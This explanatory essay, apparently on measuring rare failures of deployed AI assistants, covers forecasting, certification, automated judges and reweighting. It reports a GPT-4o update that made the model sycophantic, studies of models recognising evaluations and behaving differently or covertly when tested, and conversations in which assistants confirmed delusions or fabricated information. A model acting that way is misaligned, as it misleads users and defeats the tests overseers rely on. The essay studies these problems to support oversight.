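Suppose the retailer tests 1,000 queries this way. The worst query has an elicitation probability of 1 per cent (10⁻²), and the tenth worst, which represents the worst in a typical hundred, has a probability of 0.01 per cent (10⁻⁴). The exponent therefore halves when the number of queries rises tenfold, from 100 to 1,000. If it keeps halving with each further tenfold increase, the worst of 10,000 queries will fail about 10 per cent of the time (10⁻¹), and the worst of 100,000 about 32 per cent of the time (10⁻⁰·⁵). Testing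 one answer to each of the original 1,000 queries would almost certainly have shown no failures.

Jones and colleagues checked such forecasts against large sets of generated queries. When they used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000 attempts to obtain dangerous information, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the settings in this experiment, the forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the time, while those from a simpler statistical model were too low 72 per cent of the time. Most of the misuse tests measured the probability of one specific harmful output, which is easier to compute than the probability of any harmful answer.

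*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) sets out the method's two main assumptions. The line must stay straight well beyond the tested range, and the test must include the kinds of query that will cause the worst failures in use. If one prompt in a hundred million makes a model comply with a request it should refuse, a test of a million prompts will probably contain none, while a deployment of ten billion will contain about a hundred. The scores of ordinary prompts may give no information about those hundred.

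Schwarzer and Niekum forecast the highest probability, across real user prompts that had been marked as toxic, that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. This may differ from the earlier results because Jones and colleagues generated the queries about each substance from a single instruction, whereas real prompts are a mixture of many kinds. Jones and colleagues also tested deployments at most a thousand times larger than the evaluation, and did not study shifts in the type of query. Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its failures follow the line more closely. This reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 in two artificial settings, but has not yet produced comparable results on a commercial system.

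Importance sampling can also estimate failure rates too low to measure by direct testing. Angell and colleagues use it to estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. Without reweighting, 500 samples with no failures would only establish an upper limit of 0.6 per cent. But each of their estimates applies to one query. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates a rate over many prompts by approaching the failure in stages. If a tenth of prompts produce a long answer, a tenth of those produce a very long one, and so on, four stages are enough to estimate the probability of a 1-in-10,000 event without waiting for it to occur by chance.

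Eshra and colleagues can do this because they generate the prompts by a mathematical rule that gives each one a known probability. They warn that the resulting rates don't estimate how often a failure will happen in deployment, and the rates varied substantially when they changed the rule.

### Changes to the model and the serving system

AI systems change after release. On 24 and 25 April 2025, for example, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please users by flattering them, validating their doubts, fuelling anger and encouraging impulsive actions.

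Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran its standard evaluations, which generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small number of users and compares their reactions, and those users seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy in its release process and decided to go ahead. By Sunday 27 April, staff monitoring early use could see that something was wrong. They changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The restoration took about 24 hours.

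OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes to GPT-4o, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the training signal that had limited sycophancy. One change rewarded answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. The company had not proactively announced the update because it expected the effect to be fairly subtle, and the model kept its name. Someone who had certified GPT-4o a month earlier would therefore have had no notice that customers were using a different version.

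Monitoring caught this fault within days, after testing had missed it. But the A/B test also measured real use, and its result was wrong. Users' approval is a poor way to detect a fault that consists of pleasing users, and monitoring that relied on the same ratings would have shown an improvement.

A system can also get worse while its *weights*, the numbers a model learns in training, stay the same. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that affected several of the company's Claude models in August and September 2025. From 5 August, one fault sent about 0.8 per cent of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers with the wrong configuration. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they spread traffic across servers, and the share reached 16 per cent in the worst hour two days later. The other two faults overlapped with this one, and one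 of them occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions.

The misrouting affected some customers far more than others. About 30 per cent of people who used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. On Amazon's cloud platform the share of misrouted requests peaked at 0.18 per cent, and on Google's it stayed below 0.0004 per cent. A certificate for "Claude Sonnet 4" that did not name the platform would have covered services whose rates of misrouting differed by orders of magnitude.

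Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the degradation, partly because the model often recovered from isolated mistakes. Users' complaints prompted the investigation, but privacy controls limited engineers' access to the conversations they needed to see. Afterwards, the company said it would run its quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve customers.

### The model, its scaffolding and its users

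Developers often test a model on its own and then build a product around it. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, write the behaviour of the product as

B = f(M, S, C)

where M is the model, S is its *scaffolding* (prompts, memory, tools and interface) and C is the context, including the users and whoever oversees them. They argue that testing M alone cannot determine B unless S and C stay fixed or make no difference. Two clinics could use the same model, one passing on its first answer and the other making it ask about current medication first. A test of the model could not distinguish between them.

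Vishwarupe and colleagues support the argument with two studies. In the first, two outside coders scored 16 benchmarks on eight aspects of interaction, from 0 (absent) to 2 (explicitly measured). They agreed on 120 of the 128 scores. No benchmark measured *verification support*, which means helping users check an answer, for example by stating its assumptions. Only τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark, received even partial credit for measuring whether users can steer how the model works.

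The second study tested whether scaffolding changes what a model does. Vishwarupe and colleagues gave three models 15 medical, legal and technical prompts under four sets of instructions, producing 180 transcripts. One set described a plain chatbot. The other three told the model to ask for missing information, to propose a plan and wait for approval, or to help the user verify the answer. The coders did not know which instructions had produced which transcript. The table shows the average scores for verification support, again from 0 to 2, on the 12 prompts that left out information the model needed.

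| Model | Plain chatbot | Ask first | Plan and confirm | Help verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
| GPT-4o | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.25 | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

Instructions to help the user verify the answer raised Claude's score to the maximum but had no measurable effect on GPT-4o. Llama scored highest as a plain chatbot, although the differences among its four averages were not statistically significant. A buyer choosing a model for this purpose would have picked Llama after comparing them as plain chatbots, but Claude after comparing them with the verification instructions added.

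Each average comes from only 12 transcripts. The study had no real users, so it provides evidence only about S, not C. The scores measure whether an answer offered help with checking, not whether anyone used that help or made a better decision because of it. Vishwarupe and colleagues acknowledge that their eight aspects come from research on human–computer interaction and that another tradition would have produced a different audit. The experiment gives good reason to test the configured product instead of the bare model, but the title's broader claim, about deployment, depends more on the formula than on the data.

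The way people use a product can change even if the developer leaves it alone. After the sycophancy episode, OpenAI observed that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice more than they had a year earlier. Test questions that matched usage in early 2024 would have included too few requests for such advice to reflect this later use. A tester who knows how the mix of requests has changed can sometimes reweight old results to fit it, but she cannot learn from them how the system handles a type of request that the old test left out.

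### Models that recognise tests

A test may also fail to represent real use because the model can tell the two apart, an ability known as *evaluation awareness*. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) measured this ability by having 12 models read transcripts and estimate the probability that each came from an evaluation. Each model's score, called AUROC, is the chance that it gives a randomly chosen test transcript a higher probability than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would score 0.5. Four open-source models scored between 0.78 and 0.81, and leading commercial models also scored well above chance. On some benchmarks, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview gave an average probability above 83 per cent that the transcript was a test.

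A model that can tell test transcripts from real ones when asked may not do so unprompted. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned being evaluated in roughly 9 per cent of transcripts in one alignment test. This figure probably understates how often the model recognised the test, because it counts only the transcripts in which the model said so.

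It is less clear how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises the evidence. Abdelnabi and Salem found in 2025 that artificially increasing or reducing a model's awareness of being tested changed its safety-relevant behaviour, but the size and even the direction of the effect differed between models. Schoen and colleagues found that adding or removing reasoning about tests changed how often a model acted covertly. But Knecht and colleagues found in 2026 that the same kind of intervention had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models.

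An effect that varies this much from model to model is still a problem for a certifier, who needs to know about one particular model. *The Evaluation Differential* reports that training OpenAI used to reduce covert behaviour also made models more aware of their situation, so part of the apparent improvement may have come from models recognising the test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a leading model because the model mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable.

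If an assistant behaves better when it recognises a test, the rule of three can put the ceiling well below the true violation rate. Suppose the refund assistant violates a constraint in 1 in 200 real conversations but never in a test it recognises, and it recognises nine tests out of ten. Its violation rate in tests is then 1 in 2,000. In 3,000 test conversations, the retailer would expect 1.5 violations instead of 15, and would have a 22 per cent chance of seeing none. If it saw none, it would put the ceiling at 0.1 per cent, a fifth of the true rate. Running more tests would only give a more precise estimate of how the assistant behaves in tests.

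Singh proves more generally that a finite assessment cannot bound the harm from a system if the system's behaviour changes once the assessment ends and nobody observes its use afterwards.

### The certifier's reply

A certifier could accept all of this and reply that it is an objection only to certificates that claim too much. The retailer's certificate might state that one version of the assistant, with a given model, prompt, hosting platform and refund limit, had a violation rate below 0.1 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence, on German and French conversations drawn from the retailer's March records. If the supplier updates the model in April, the retailer has to test again.

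Vishwarupe and colleagues recommend something similar, despite their doubts about current testing. They want researchers to replace the claim that a model "is aligned" with one that specifies the model, the scaffolding, the context and the quality measured. A certifier could adopt the wording of their template almost unchanged, though they don't intend it as a certification scheme.

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, show how narrow a safety claim might have to be for a much more capable system. A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in a given setting. Theirs concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent works in a data centre that has no outside connection and that the developers reset regularly, and the argument applies only where a small number of errors can do only a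 small amount of damage. Buhl and colleagues do not think anyone can make a strong case of this kind yet. Even this narrow claim would require work after release, because the error rate must stay below a set limit throughout deployment. They hope to ensure this by continuing to train the system while people use it.

Supporters of certification also argue that buyers need it. In *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026) compare AI to a market in which customers cannot tell good products from bad ones and therefore will not pay extra for the good ones. They cite a survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners in which only 14 per cent rated their own ability to assess AI risks as good. An independent certificate would give such people a usable signal. But Papakonstantinou and colleagues concede that even a flawless evaluation before release captures only a single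 moment, and they want certifiers to examine real-world outcomes over time.

A large company can easily afford to re-test after each change when it is testing for moderate failure rates. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in roughly a year. If a test needs 8,600 conversations to distinguish a failure rate of 0.1 per cent from 0.2 per cent, five tests need 43,000, which one person could judge in about 720 hours at a minute each. But if a harm must occur less than once in 10 million uses, each test would need 30 million conversations in which it never occurs.

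The reply is weaker for evaluation awareness. A certificate can truthfully state how a system behaved in test conversations, but that is of little use to customers if the system behaves differently with them. The GPT-4o case is also awkward for the certifier, because OpenAI tested the new version but had no test for the fault that mattered. It added one only after people had experienced the problem.

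Re-testing after a change also requires someone to know that a relevant change has occurred. Anthropic's engineers regarded their adjustment of 29 August as routine, and when complaints rose sharply that day they didn't immediately connect the two. A rule requiring a new test whenever the model changed would not have applied, since the model was the same. Such a rule would also miss changes in what customers ask the retailer's assistant about, as with the faulty kettles. The retailer would learn of those changes only by looking at the customers' questions.

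## How are outcome rates estimated from live use?

Suppose the retailer's assistant holds 100,000 conversations in March, and the retailer wants to know how many ended in a wrongful refund or refusal. One employee, judging a conversation a minute, would need about ten months to read them all. The retailer could have staff read a sample, let a model judge every conversation, or combine the two. Any of these can work for common failures, but when failures are rare, a small error in sampling or judging can be larger than the failure rate itself.

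### The event and the unit

A violation must be defined precisely enough for two checkers to agree on it before anyone can count violations. "A bad refund decision" is too vague, but a checker can compare "refused a refund that the returns policy required on that date" with the order record. Many harms leave no such record. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service, for signs that the assistant was disempowering people, which means leading them to false beliefs or to judgements and actions at odds with their own values. A transcript seldom reveals a person's values, so the researchers mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. For example, a conversation had severe "reality distortion potential" if the assistant confirmed delusional beliefs or supplied fabricated information. A classifier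 can look for that in a transcript, but it is only a risk factor for the harm.

The choice of unit can change a rate severalfold. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) gave estimates for three kinds of distress, each in two units.

| Possible sign | Share of users active in a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
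| Suicidal thinking or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The weekly figure includes a user after a single relevant conversation, whatever their other messages are about, so the rates per user are three to seven times the rates per message. The definitions in the second row also differ, because the user figure covers explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure also covers implicit signs and suicidal ideation. Someone planning a crisis service needs the number of people, while someone estimating how often the model must respond well needs the number of messages.

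For the retailer's assistant, a sensible unit is the refund request. A customer who asks about one kettle in three conversations and is wrongly refused each time is owed one refund, but a count by conversation would record three violations. The unit also matters for the Netflix system described in *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026), which writes short explanations of why a member might like a title. Many members may see the same explanation, so the share of explanations that are bad can differ greatly from the share of views in which a member sees a bad one.

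Repeated uses by one person are also not independent. A customer whose dialect confuses the assistant will probably confuse it again. Statisticians approximate the resulting loss of information with the *design effect*, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of conversations per customer and ρ measures how alike one customer's outcomes are, from 0 to 1. Suppose the 2,000 conversations that the retailer's staff checked came from 500 customers, four each, and ρ is 0.5. The design effect is then 2.5, so the sample gives about as much information as 800 independent conversations. The interval for the violation rate, based on 12 violations, widens from 0.34–1.05 per cent to about 0.25–1.42 per cent.

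One remedy is to calculate the interval by resampling people instead of conversations, a method called a cluster bootstrap. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used this method in a study of reviews of 82 scientific papers. A model had judged 65,704 pairs of items for similarity. Pairs from the same paper tend to resemble each other, so the researchers resampled whole papers 10,000 times.

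### Complaints and incident reports

Complaints are cheap to count, and they seem to measure harm directly. But the expected number of complaints is a product of three quantities:

complaints = uses × violation rate × chance that an affected person complains

If the retailer receives 40 complaints in March and 80 in April, the violation rate may have doubled, or sales may have doubled, or the retailer may have added a complaint button. Dividing complaints by the number of uses accounts for growth in use, but the chance that a violation leads to a complaint is still unknown and can differ between countries and kinds of harm.

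Users had also liked the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, and Sharma and colleagues found a similar pattern. Among conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. But ratings were well below average for conversations in which users showed that they had acted on the assistant's advice against their own values. Users often expressed regret in these conversations.

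Trends in the same ratings archive are hard to interpret. Sharma and colleagues found that disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 in more than 500,000 rated conversations. They could not tell whether the assistant had changed, people had become more willing to disclose personal troubles, or different people were leaving ratings. They also suggest that as models improve, fewer people will complain about simple mistakes, so personal conversations will make up a larger share of the feedback even if they are no more common in use.

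An absence of complaints is weak evidence too. During a five-week test on tens of millions of members, Netflix received no complaints from them about the quality of its explanations. Yet staff who reviewed a sample each week repeatedly found explanations that met every formal criterion but were confusing or oddly framed. Few people would write to a company about an awkward sentence. When a complaint or incident report does reveal a new type of failure, the retailer can look for it in a sample it has drawn itself.

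### Random, stratified and two-stage samples

In a simple random sample, every conversation has the same chance of selection, so the share of violations in the sample is an unbiased estimate of the share in all conversations. But reviewers spend nearly all their time on conversations without violations. If 0.25 per cent of all conversations contain a violation, a reviewer would read 400, on average, to find each one.

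A *stratified* sample divides the conversations into groups and draws from each separately. If one country has a twentieth of the retailer's customers, a random sample of 2,000 conversations would include about 100 from that country, too few to say much about it. The retailer could instead take 500 from each of its four countries. To calculate an overall rate, it would then have to weight each country's result by its share of customers, or the smallest country would count for too much.

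Netflix samples explanations for human review according to what its automated judge decided. The judge checks each explanation, returns a faulty one for rewriting up to three times, and drops it if it still fails. Each week during the tests, Kong and colleagues drew about 300 explanations from three groups (passed at once, passed after rewriting, and dropped), with extra weight on newer titles. At least three people rated each explanation, and the majority decided. This is a good way to check the judge where it is likely to fail, but the raw share of failures in the sample is not the defect rate that members experience. The researchers give a similar warning about their benchmark of some 900 explanations. They deliberately included about 54 per cent failures, far more than the system normally produces, to measure how often the judge caught them.

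In a *two-stage* sample, a cheap classifier screens every conversation, then humans label a random part of both the flagged and the unflagged ones. For example, the classifier might flag 1,200 of the retailer's 100,000 conversations, and staff might label 4,300 in all.

| Group | Conversations | Labelled | Violations found | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,200 | 300 | 51 | 204 |
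| Not flagged | 98,800 | 4,000 | 2 | 49 |

The estimate is 253 violations, or 0.25 per cent. Its margin of error is roughly 0.09 percentage points, compared with 0.15 for a simple random sample of 4,300, because staff labelled a larger share of the conversations where violations are concentrated. If they had labelled only flagged conversations, they would have reported 204 violations and missed about a fifth of the total without knowing it. The estimate for unflagged conversations is the least reliable part, because it is based on only two violations, each counted as about 25.

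Sharma and colleagues also screened in two stages, but used a model at each. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, removed conversations with little relevance, and a larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest. To check the first stage, the researchers ran both models on 5,000 rated conversations. The small model removed 78 per cent of them, including about 12 per cent of those in which the larger model found moderate or severe disempowerment potential or a related risk such as vulnerability. Because this check compared the models only with each other, it could not detect harmful conversations that both overlooked.

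### Correcting an imperfect judge

Two-stage sampling needs thousands of fresh human labels every month. A cheaper plan is to measure an automated judge's errors once and then correct its monthly totals. *Sensitivity* is the share of real violations that the judge flags, and *specificity* is the share of acceptable conversations that it leaves alone. If θ is the true violation rate, s the sensitivity and f the rate of false flags (one minus the specificity), the judge will flag a share

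p = sθ + f(1 − θ)

of all conversations. Solving for the true rate gives

θ = (p − f) / (s − f)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for disease rates measured with imperfect tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language models that grade other models' answers.

If the retailer's judge flags 1.2 per cent of 100,000 conversations, with a sensitivity of 80 per cent and a specificity of 99 per cent, the true violation rate is (0.012 − 0.01) / (0.80 − 0.01), or about 0.25 per cent. About 1,000 of the 1,200 flagged conversations were acceptable. If the specificity is 98.8 per cent, the judge wrongly flags two more of every thousand acceptable conversations. False flags then account for all 1,200, and the estimate falls from about 250 violations to zero. At 98.7 per cent, the estimate would be negative.

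The retailer therefore needs to measure specificity very precisely. Suppose that when staff tested the judge, it wrongly flagged 10 of 1,000 acceptable conversations and caught 80 of 100 violations. The interval that Lee and colleagues recommend, which includes uncertainty about the judge's errors, then runs from zero to about 0.95 per cent. Almost 99 per cent of the variance comes from measuring specificity, so having the judge read ten times as many conversations would hardly narrow the interval.

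Staff could have estimated the rate better without the judge. If they had labelled 1,100 random conversations from March and found three violations, the Wilson interval would have run from 0.09 to 0.80 per cent. They also would not have needed to find 100 real violations to test the judge on, which at this rate would take about 40,000 randomly chosen conversations. Lee and colleagues identify conditions in which their method is more precise than human labels alone, but these depend on the true rate as well as the judge's accuracy. In one of their examples, about 200 labelled answers are enough for an interval ten percentage points wide. That is useful for comparing two models that answer about half of all questions correctly, but too wide to check a limit of 1 per cent.

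The correction is attractive mainly because the retailer can reuse one set of error rates. Lee and colleagues prove that it remains unbiased when the mix of acceptable and unacceptable cases changes, provided that the judge's chance of error depends only on whether a case is acceptable. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, finds that this condition can fail badly. He summarises a judge's quality as J = sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 0 for a judge no better than chance and 1 for a perfect one. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large had a J of 0.09 when grading one model's answers and 0.38 when grading another's. When Fiedler applied one set of error rates to both models, in one comparison he got the wrong model as the more accurate, with high confidence.

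This matters whenever the retailer replaces its assistant. Suppose the new version makes as many mistakes as the old one but writes longer replies that are harder to judge, so the judge's specificity falls from 99 to 98.8 per cent. The judge will then flag 1.4 per cent of conversations. Correcting that figure with the old error rates gives 0.51 per cent, so the violation rate appears to have doubled. J barely changes, from 0.79 to 0.788. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, but anyone monitoring rare events needs to report specificity separately.

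### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids having to assume that old error rates still apply. The retailer has the judge assess every conversation and staff label a random sample of the same conversations. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, give the estimate of an average as

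estimate = average of the judge's verdicts on all cases + average of (human label − judge's verdict) on the labelled cases

Suppose the judge flags 1.2 per cent of all conversations. In a random sample of 2,000, it flags 24 and staff find 5 violations. The correction is (5 − 24) / 2,000, or −0.95 percentage points, which lowers the estimate from 1.2 to 0.25 per cent. This method doesn't require knowing the judge's sensitivity or specificity, and a bad judge doesn't bias the result, because the sample measures the judge's average error directly.

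A bad judge can, however, make the estimate less precise. If the sample had contained five more false flags, the correction would have been −1.2 points and the estimate zero, even though staff had found the same five violations. When the judge has a sensitivity of 80 per cent and a specificity of 99 per cent, this estimate has about four times the variance of one made by counting the violations in the human-labelled sample. Song and colleagues show that when humans label only a small fraction of cases, the method is more precise than using human labels alone only if the covariance between the judge's verdicts and the human labels exceeds half the variance of the verdicts. The retailer's judge falls well short of this threshold because most of its flags are false.

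A refinement called PPI++ starts from the human result and lets the judge adjust it by a chosen amount. In the form that Fiedler gives, the estimate is

human rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate on all cases − judge's rate in the sample)

where λ is chosen to minimise the variance. For the retailer's judge the best λ is about 0.17. In the unlucky sample, where the judge flagged 29 of 2,000, the estimate becomes 0.25 + 0.17 × (1.2 − 1.45), or 0.21 per cent, a much smaller error. But the gain over human labels is modest. The 2,000 labels are worth about 2,300.

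Automated judges help much more with common outcomes than with rare ones. If 30 per cent of conversations ended with a question unanswered, and the judge correctly classified 90 per cent of both answered and unanswered conversations, PPI++ would make an estimate from 2,000 labels about as precise as one from 5,000 labels without the judge. A retailer might therefore use the judge's verdicts to estimate how often customers leave without an answer, but use its flags for wrongful refusals mainly to choose which conversations staff should read.

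The method requires the labelled conversations to come from the same population as the rest, so labels from March can't correct verdicts from June if the judge's errors have changed. The retailer also must not train the judge on the conversations it later uses for the correction. Song and colleagues call this double-dipping and show, using house-price data, that it makes the intervals too narrow.

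Human labels contain errors too. OpenAI had psychiatrists and psychologists review more than 1,800 responses to people in serious distress, and they agreed 71 to 77 per cent of the time on whether a response was desirable. If two raters agree 75 per cent of the time, are equally accurate and err independently, each is right about 85 per cent of the time, and a majority of three would be right about 94 per cent. That calculation assumes there is a correct answer, but some of the clinicians may have held different standards. All the corrections in this section estimate what the human raters would have said.

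### Outcomes that arrive late or never

A wrongly refused customer may take weeks to dispute the charge with her bank. If the retailer compares March's disputes with April's on the first of May, April will look better partly because many of its disputes have yet to arrive. The retailer should compare batches of conversations at the same age, or adjust for the delay. If 12 disputes have arrived thirty days after a batch of conversations, and 60 per cent of disputes in earlier batches had arrived by that age, it should expect about 20 in total. This adjustment works only while the delays stay similar. If banks made disputes easier to file and customers filed them sooner, the retailer would overestimate how often violations occurred.

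Vadlamani and colleagues point out that labels may be unavailable as well as delayed, and adjusting for delay cannot recover outcomes that nobody reports. A customer who believes a wrongful refusal was correct will not dispute it. Staff can find such cases by checking a random sample of refusals against the orders and the returns policy. For harms in people's private lives, the equivalent would be to interview a random sample of users, though some would decline.

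Sharma and colleagues looked in the conversations for signs that disempowerment had actually occurred. They found evidence in 0.048 per cent of conversations that users had adopted false beliefs and acted on them, and in 0.018 per cent that users had taken actions they regretted. They regard both figures as probable lower bounds. A user who loses a friend after sending a message the assistant wrote, for example, may never return to the conversation to mention it. The researchers found no cases in which the assistant had demonstrably displaced a user's moral judgement, but they caution that this is not evidence that none occurred, since people may not notice such a change in themselves for years.

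### Published rates from live traffic

Sharma and colleagues studied 1.5 million conversations that took place between 12 and 19 December 2025. The most common severe problem was reality distortion potential, which appeared in 0.076 per cent of them. In about one conversation in 300, the user was severely vulnerable, for example in an acute crisis. The rate of moderate or severe disempowerment potential of any kind was about 8 per cent in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but below 1 per cent in software development, which made up some 40 per cent of traffic. The overall rate would therefore fall if more programmers signed up, even if the assistant's behaviour did not change.

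With 1.5 million conversations, the Wilson interval around 0.076 per cent is narrow, from about 0.072 to 0.081, but it reflects only sampling error. The researchers compared Opus 4.5 with human ratings on 350 judgements from 50 conversations. On a four-point scale from none to severe, the model gave the same rating in 74 per cent of cases and was within one point in 96 per cent. This agreement is respectable, but 50 conversations are far too few to measure a very low rate of false flags. If the models wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors would make up about two-thirds of the reported rate. Missed cases, by contrast, would lower the reported rate. Sharma and colleagues say that their results should not be read as high-precision estimates, and the narrow interval does not change that. The study provides fairly good evidence that severe cases are rare and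 that moderate or severe ones are concentrated in personal conversations.

OpenAI describes its figures as initial estimates that may change materially, and gives no sample size, interval or error rate for them. It notes in a footnote that when a condition affects one person in 10,000, even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Its estimate for messages with signs of psychosis or mania is also one in 10,000, so a classifier that wrongly flagged one message in 10,000 could produce that figure even if it found no real cases. The figures are still important because ChatGPT has so many users. Sharma and colleagues cite a press report of more than 800 million weekly users, and 0.15 per cent of 800 million is 1.2 million people.

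OpenAI also estimates that an update to its GPT-5 model reduced undesirable responses in live traffic by 65 to 80 per cent, depending on the subject. Comparing two versions can cancel some of a judge's errors if the judge makes the same errors on both, but that assumption failed in Fiedler's biology test. Independent clinicians found 39 to 52 per cent fewer undesirable responses from the new model than from GPT-4o. Because they used a different predecessor and conversations chosen to be difficult, their ratings support OpenAI's claim of a reduction more than its estimate of the size.

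Netflix samples the most carefully of the three companies, collecting fresh human labels each week and using several raters per case. It reports that its judge stayed within the range of agreement among human raters throughout the five-week test. But it publishes no defect rate for the explanations that members saw, and it withholds the criteria that define a defect.

### Privacy and outside verification

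Users' conversations with AI systems include medical fears, affairs and suicidal thoughts, and most people who wrote them did not expect an employee to read them. To address this, Anthropic uses a tool called Clio, which Sharma and colleagues used for their study. Language models read each conversation, rate it and write a short description of the relevant behaviour. Software groups similar descriptions, and a model summarises each group, using illustrative phrases instead of verbatim quotations. Researchers see totals and summaries. This lets them study 1.5 million private conversations from a week's traffic, which no ethical review would allow a team of people to read casually. It can also reveal patterns that nobody had thought to count.

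Privacy protections can make these rates harder to estimate. The human labels used to check the models came from conversations that users had rated, which differ from ordinary ones. Song and colleagues show that if the chance that a case is labeled depends on its unknown outcome, every method they examine is biased, including one that uses human labels alone. A rule that lets staff read conversations only with the user's consent can easily create this dependence, since people in the worst trouble may be the least willing to share. Sharma and colleagues also noticed during development that some summaries misrepresented the conversations, an error that someone who sees only the summaries cannot detect. Because Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for a limited time, Sharma and colleagues had to use the rated ones to study the trend over a year.

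Outsiders can check even less. Vadlamani and colleagues classify external researchers and civil society as having *black-box* access, meaning that they can send inputs to a system and observe its outputs. They can find failures this way, but they can't measure how often real users encounter them. Anthropic's researchers published their prompts and definitions, so another company could repeat the measurement on its own traffic, but nobody outside Anthropic can use them to confirm the 0.076 per cent figure.

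An auditor under a duty of confidentiality would be a better remedy than full public access to the conversations. The auditor could learn most of what matters by choosing the random sample and labelling a few thousand conversations inside the company's systems, and could then publish only the counts. The auditor could also plant conversations with known labels among the real ones to measure the judge's errors. If users must consent before the auditor reads anything, the auditor should also publish how many refused.

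## How far does evidence from one environment carry to another?

The retailer can estimate the violation rate among March's customers from a well-drawn sample of that month's conversations. It usually wants to know about other customers too, such as next month's or those in the fifth country. Whether the March estimate is any guide to them depends on what differs between the two environments.

### A change in the mix of customers

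Suppose the assistant breaks a constraint in 0.1 per cent of conversations with customers who type their requests and in 2 per cent of those with customers who send photographs of receipts. If the second group accounts for 5 per cent of conversations, the overall violation rate is 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 2, or about 0.2 per cent. If its share rises to 20 per cent, the overall rate becomes 0.80 × 0.1 + 0.20 × 2, or 0.48 per cent. The overall rate more than doubles, although the rate within each group stays the same.

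The retailer can work out the new rate by *reweighting* old conversations. A sample of 10,000 with the old mix has about 500 conversations involving photographs, while the new mix would have 2,000. Each of the 500 therefore counts four times (0.20/0.05), and each of the other 9,500 counts 0.84 times (0.80/0.95). If the sample contains the expected 10 violations with photographs and 9.5 without, the weighted total is 40 + 8 = 48 in 10,000, or 0.48 per cent.

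More generally, let P(x) be the share of old conversations with input x, Q(x) the share of new ones, and r(x) the chance that input x leads to a violation. The new violation rate is

Σ Q(x) · r(x) = Σ P(x) · [Q(x)/P(x)] · r(x)

The right-hand side is an average over the old conversations in which a violation on input x counts w(x) = Q(x)/P(x) times. With n old conversations, the retailer can estimate it as

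(1/n) · Σ w(xᵢ) · vᵢ

where vᵢ is 1 if conversation i contained a violation and 0 if it did not. Testers who deliberately over-sample hazards use the same device to recover the original rate.

The derivation requires *overlap*, meaning that every kind of input in the new environment must also occur in the old one. Otherwise, calculating the weight would require dividing by zero. For example, if no customer in the sample wrote in Polish, reweighting can't produce a rate for Poland. The derivation also requires r(x), the relation between input and outcome, to be the same in both environments.

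Reweighting makes an estimate less precise even when both conditions hold. The estimate of 0.48 per cent depends mostly on ten violations that each count four times, so it is only about as precise as an estimate from 2,900 fresh conversations with the new mix.

If the retailer doesn't know the new mix, it can still calculate a worst case. *Distributionally robust risk evaluation with an isotonic constraint* (2024) does this by taking the highest risk over a set of plausible target distributions. If the retailer is confident that photographs will feature in at most 30 per cent of conversations, its worst-case violation rate is 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 2, or 0.67 per cent.

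That calculation relies on knowing the rate in each group. *Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery* (2025) gives a bound that doesn't:

new risk ≤ old risk + √(½ · KL)

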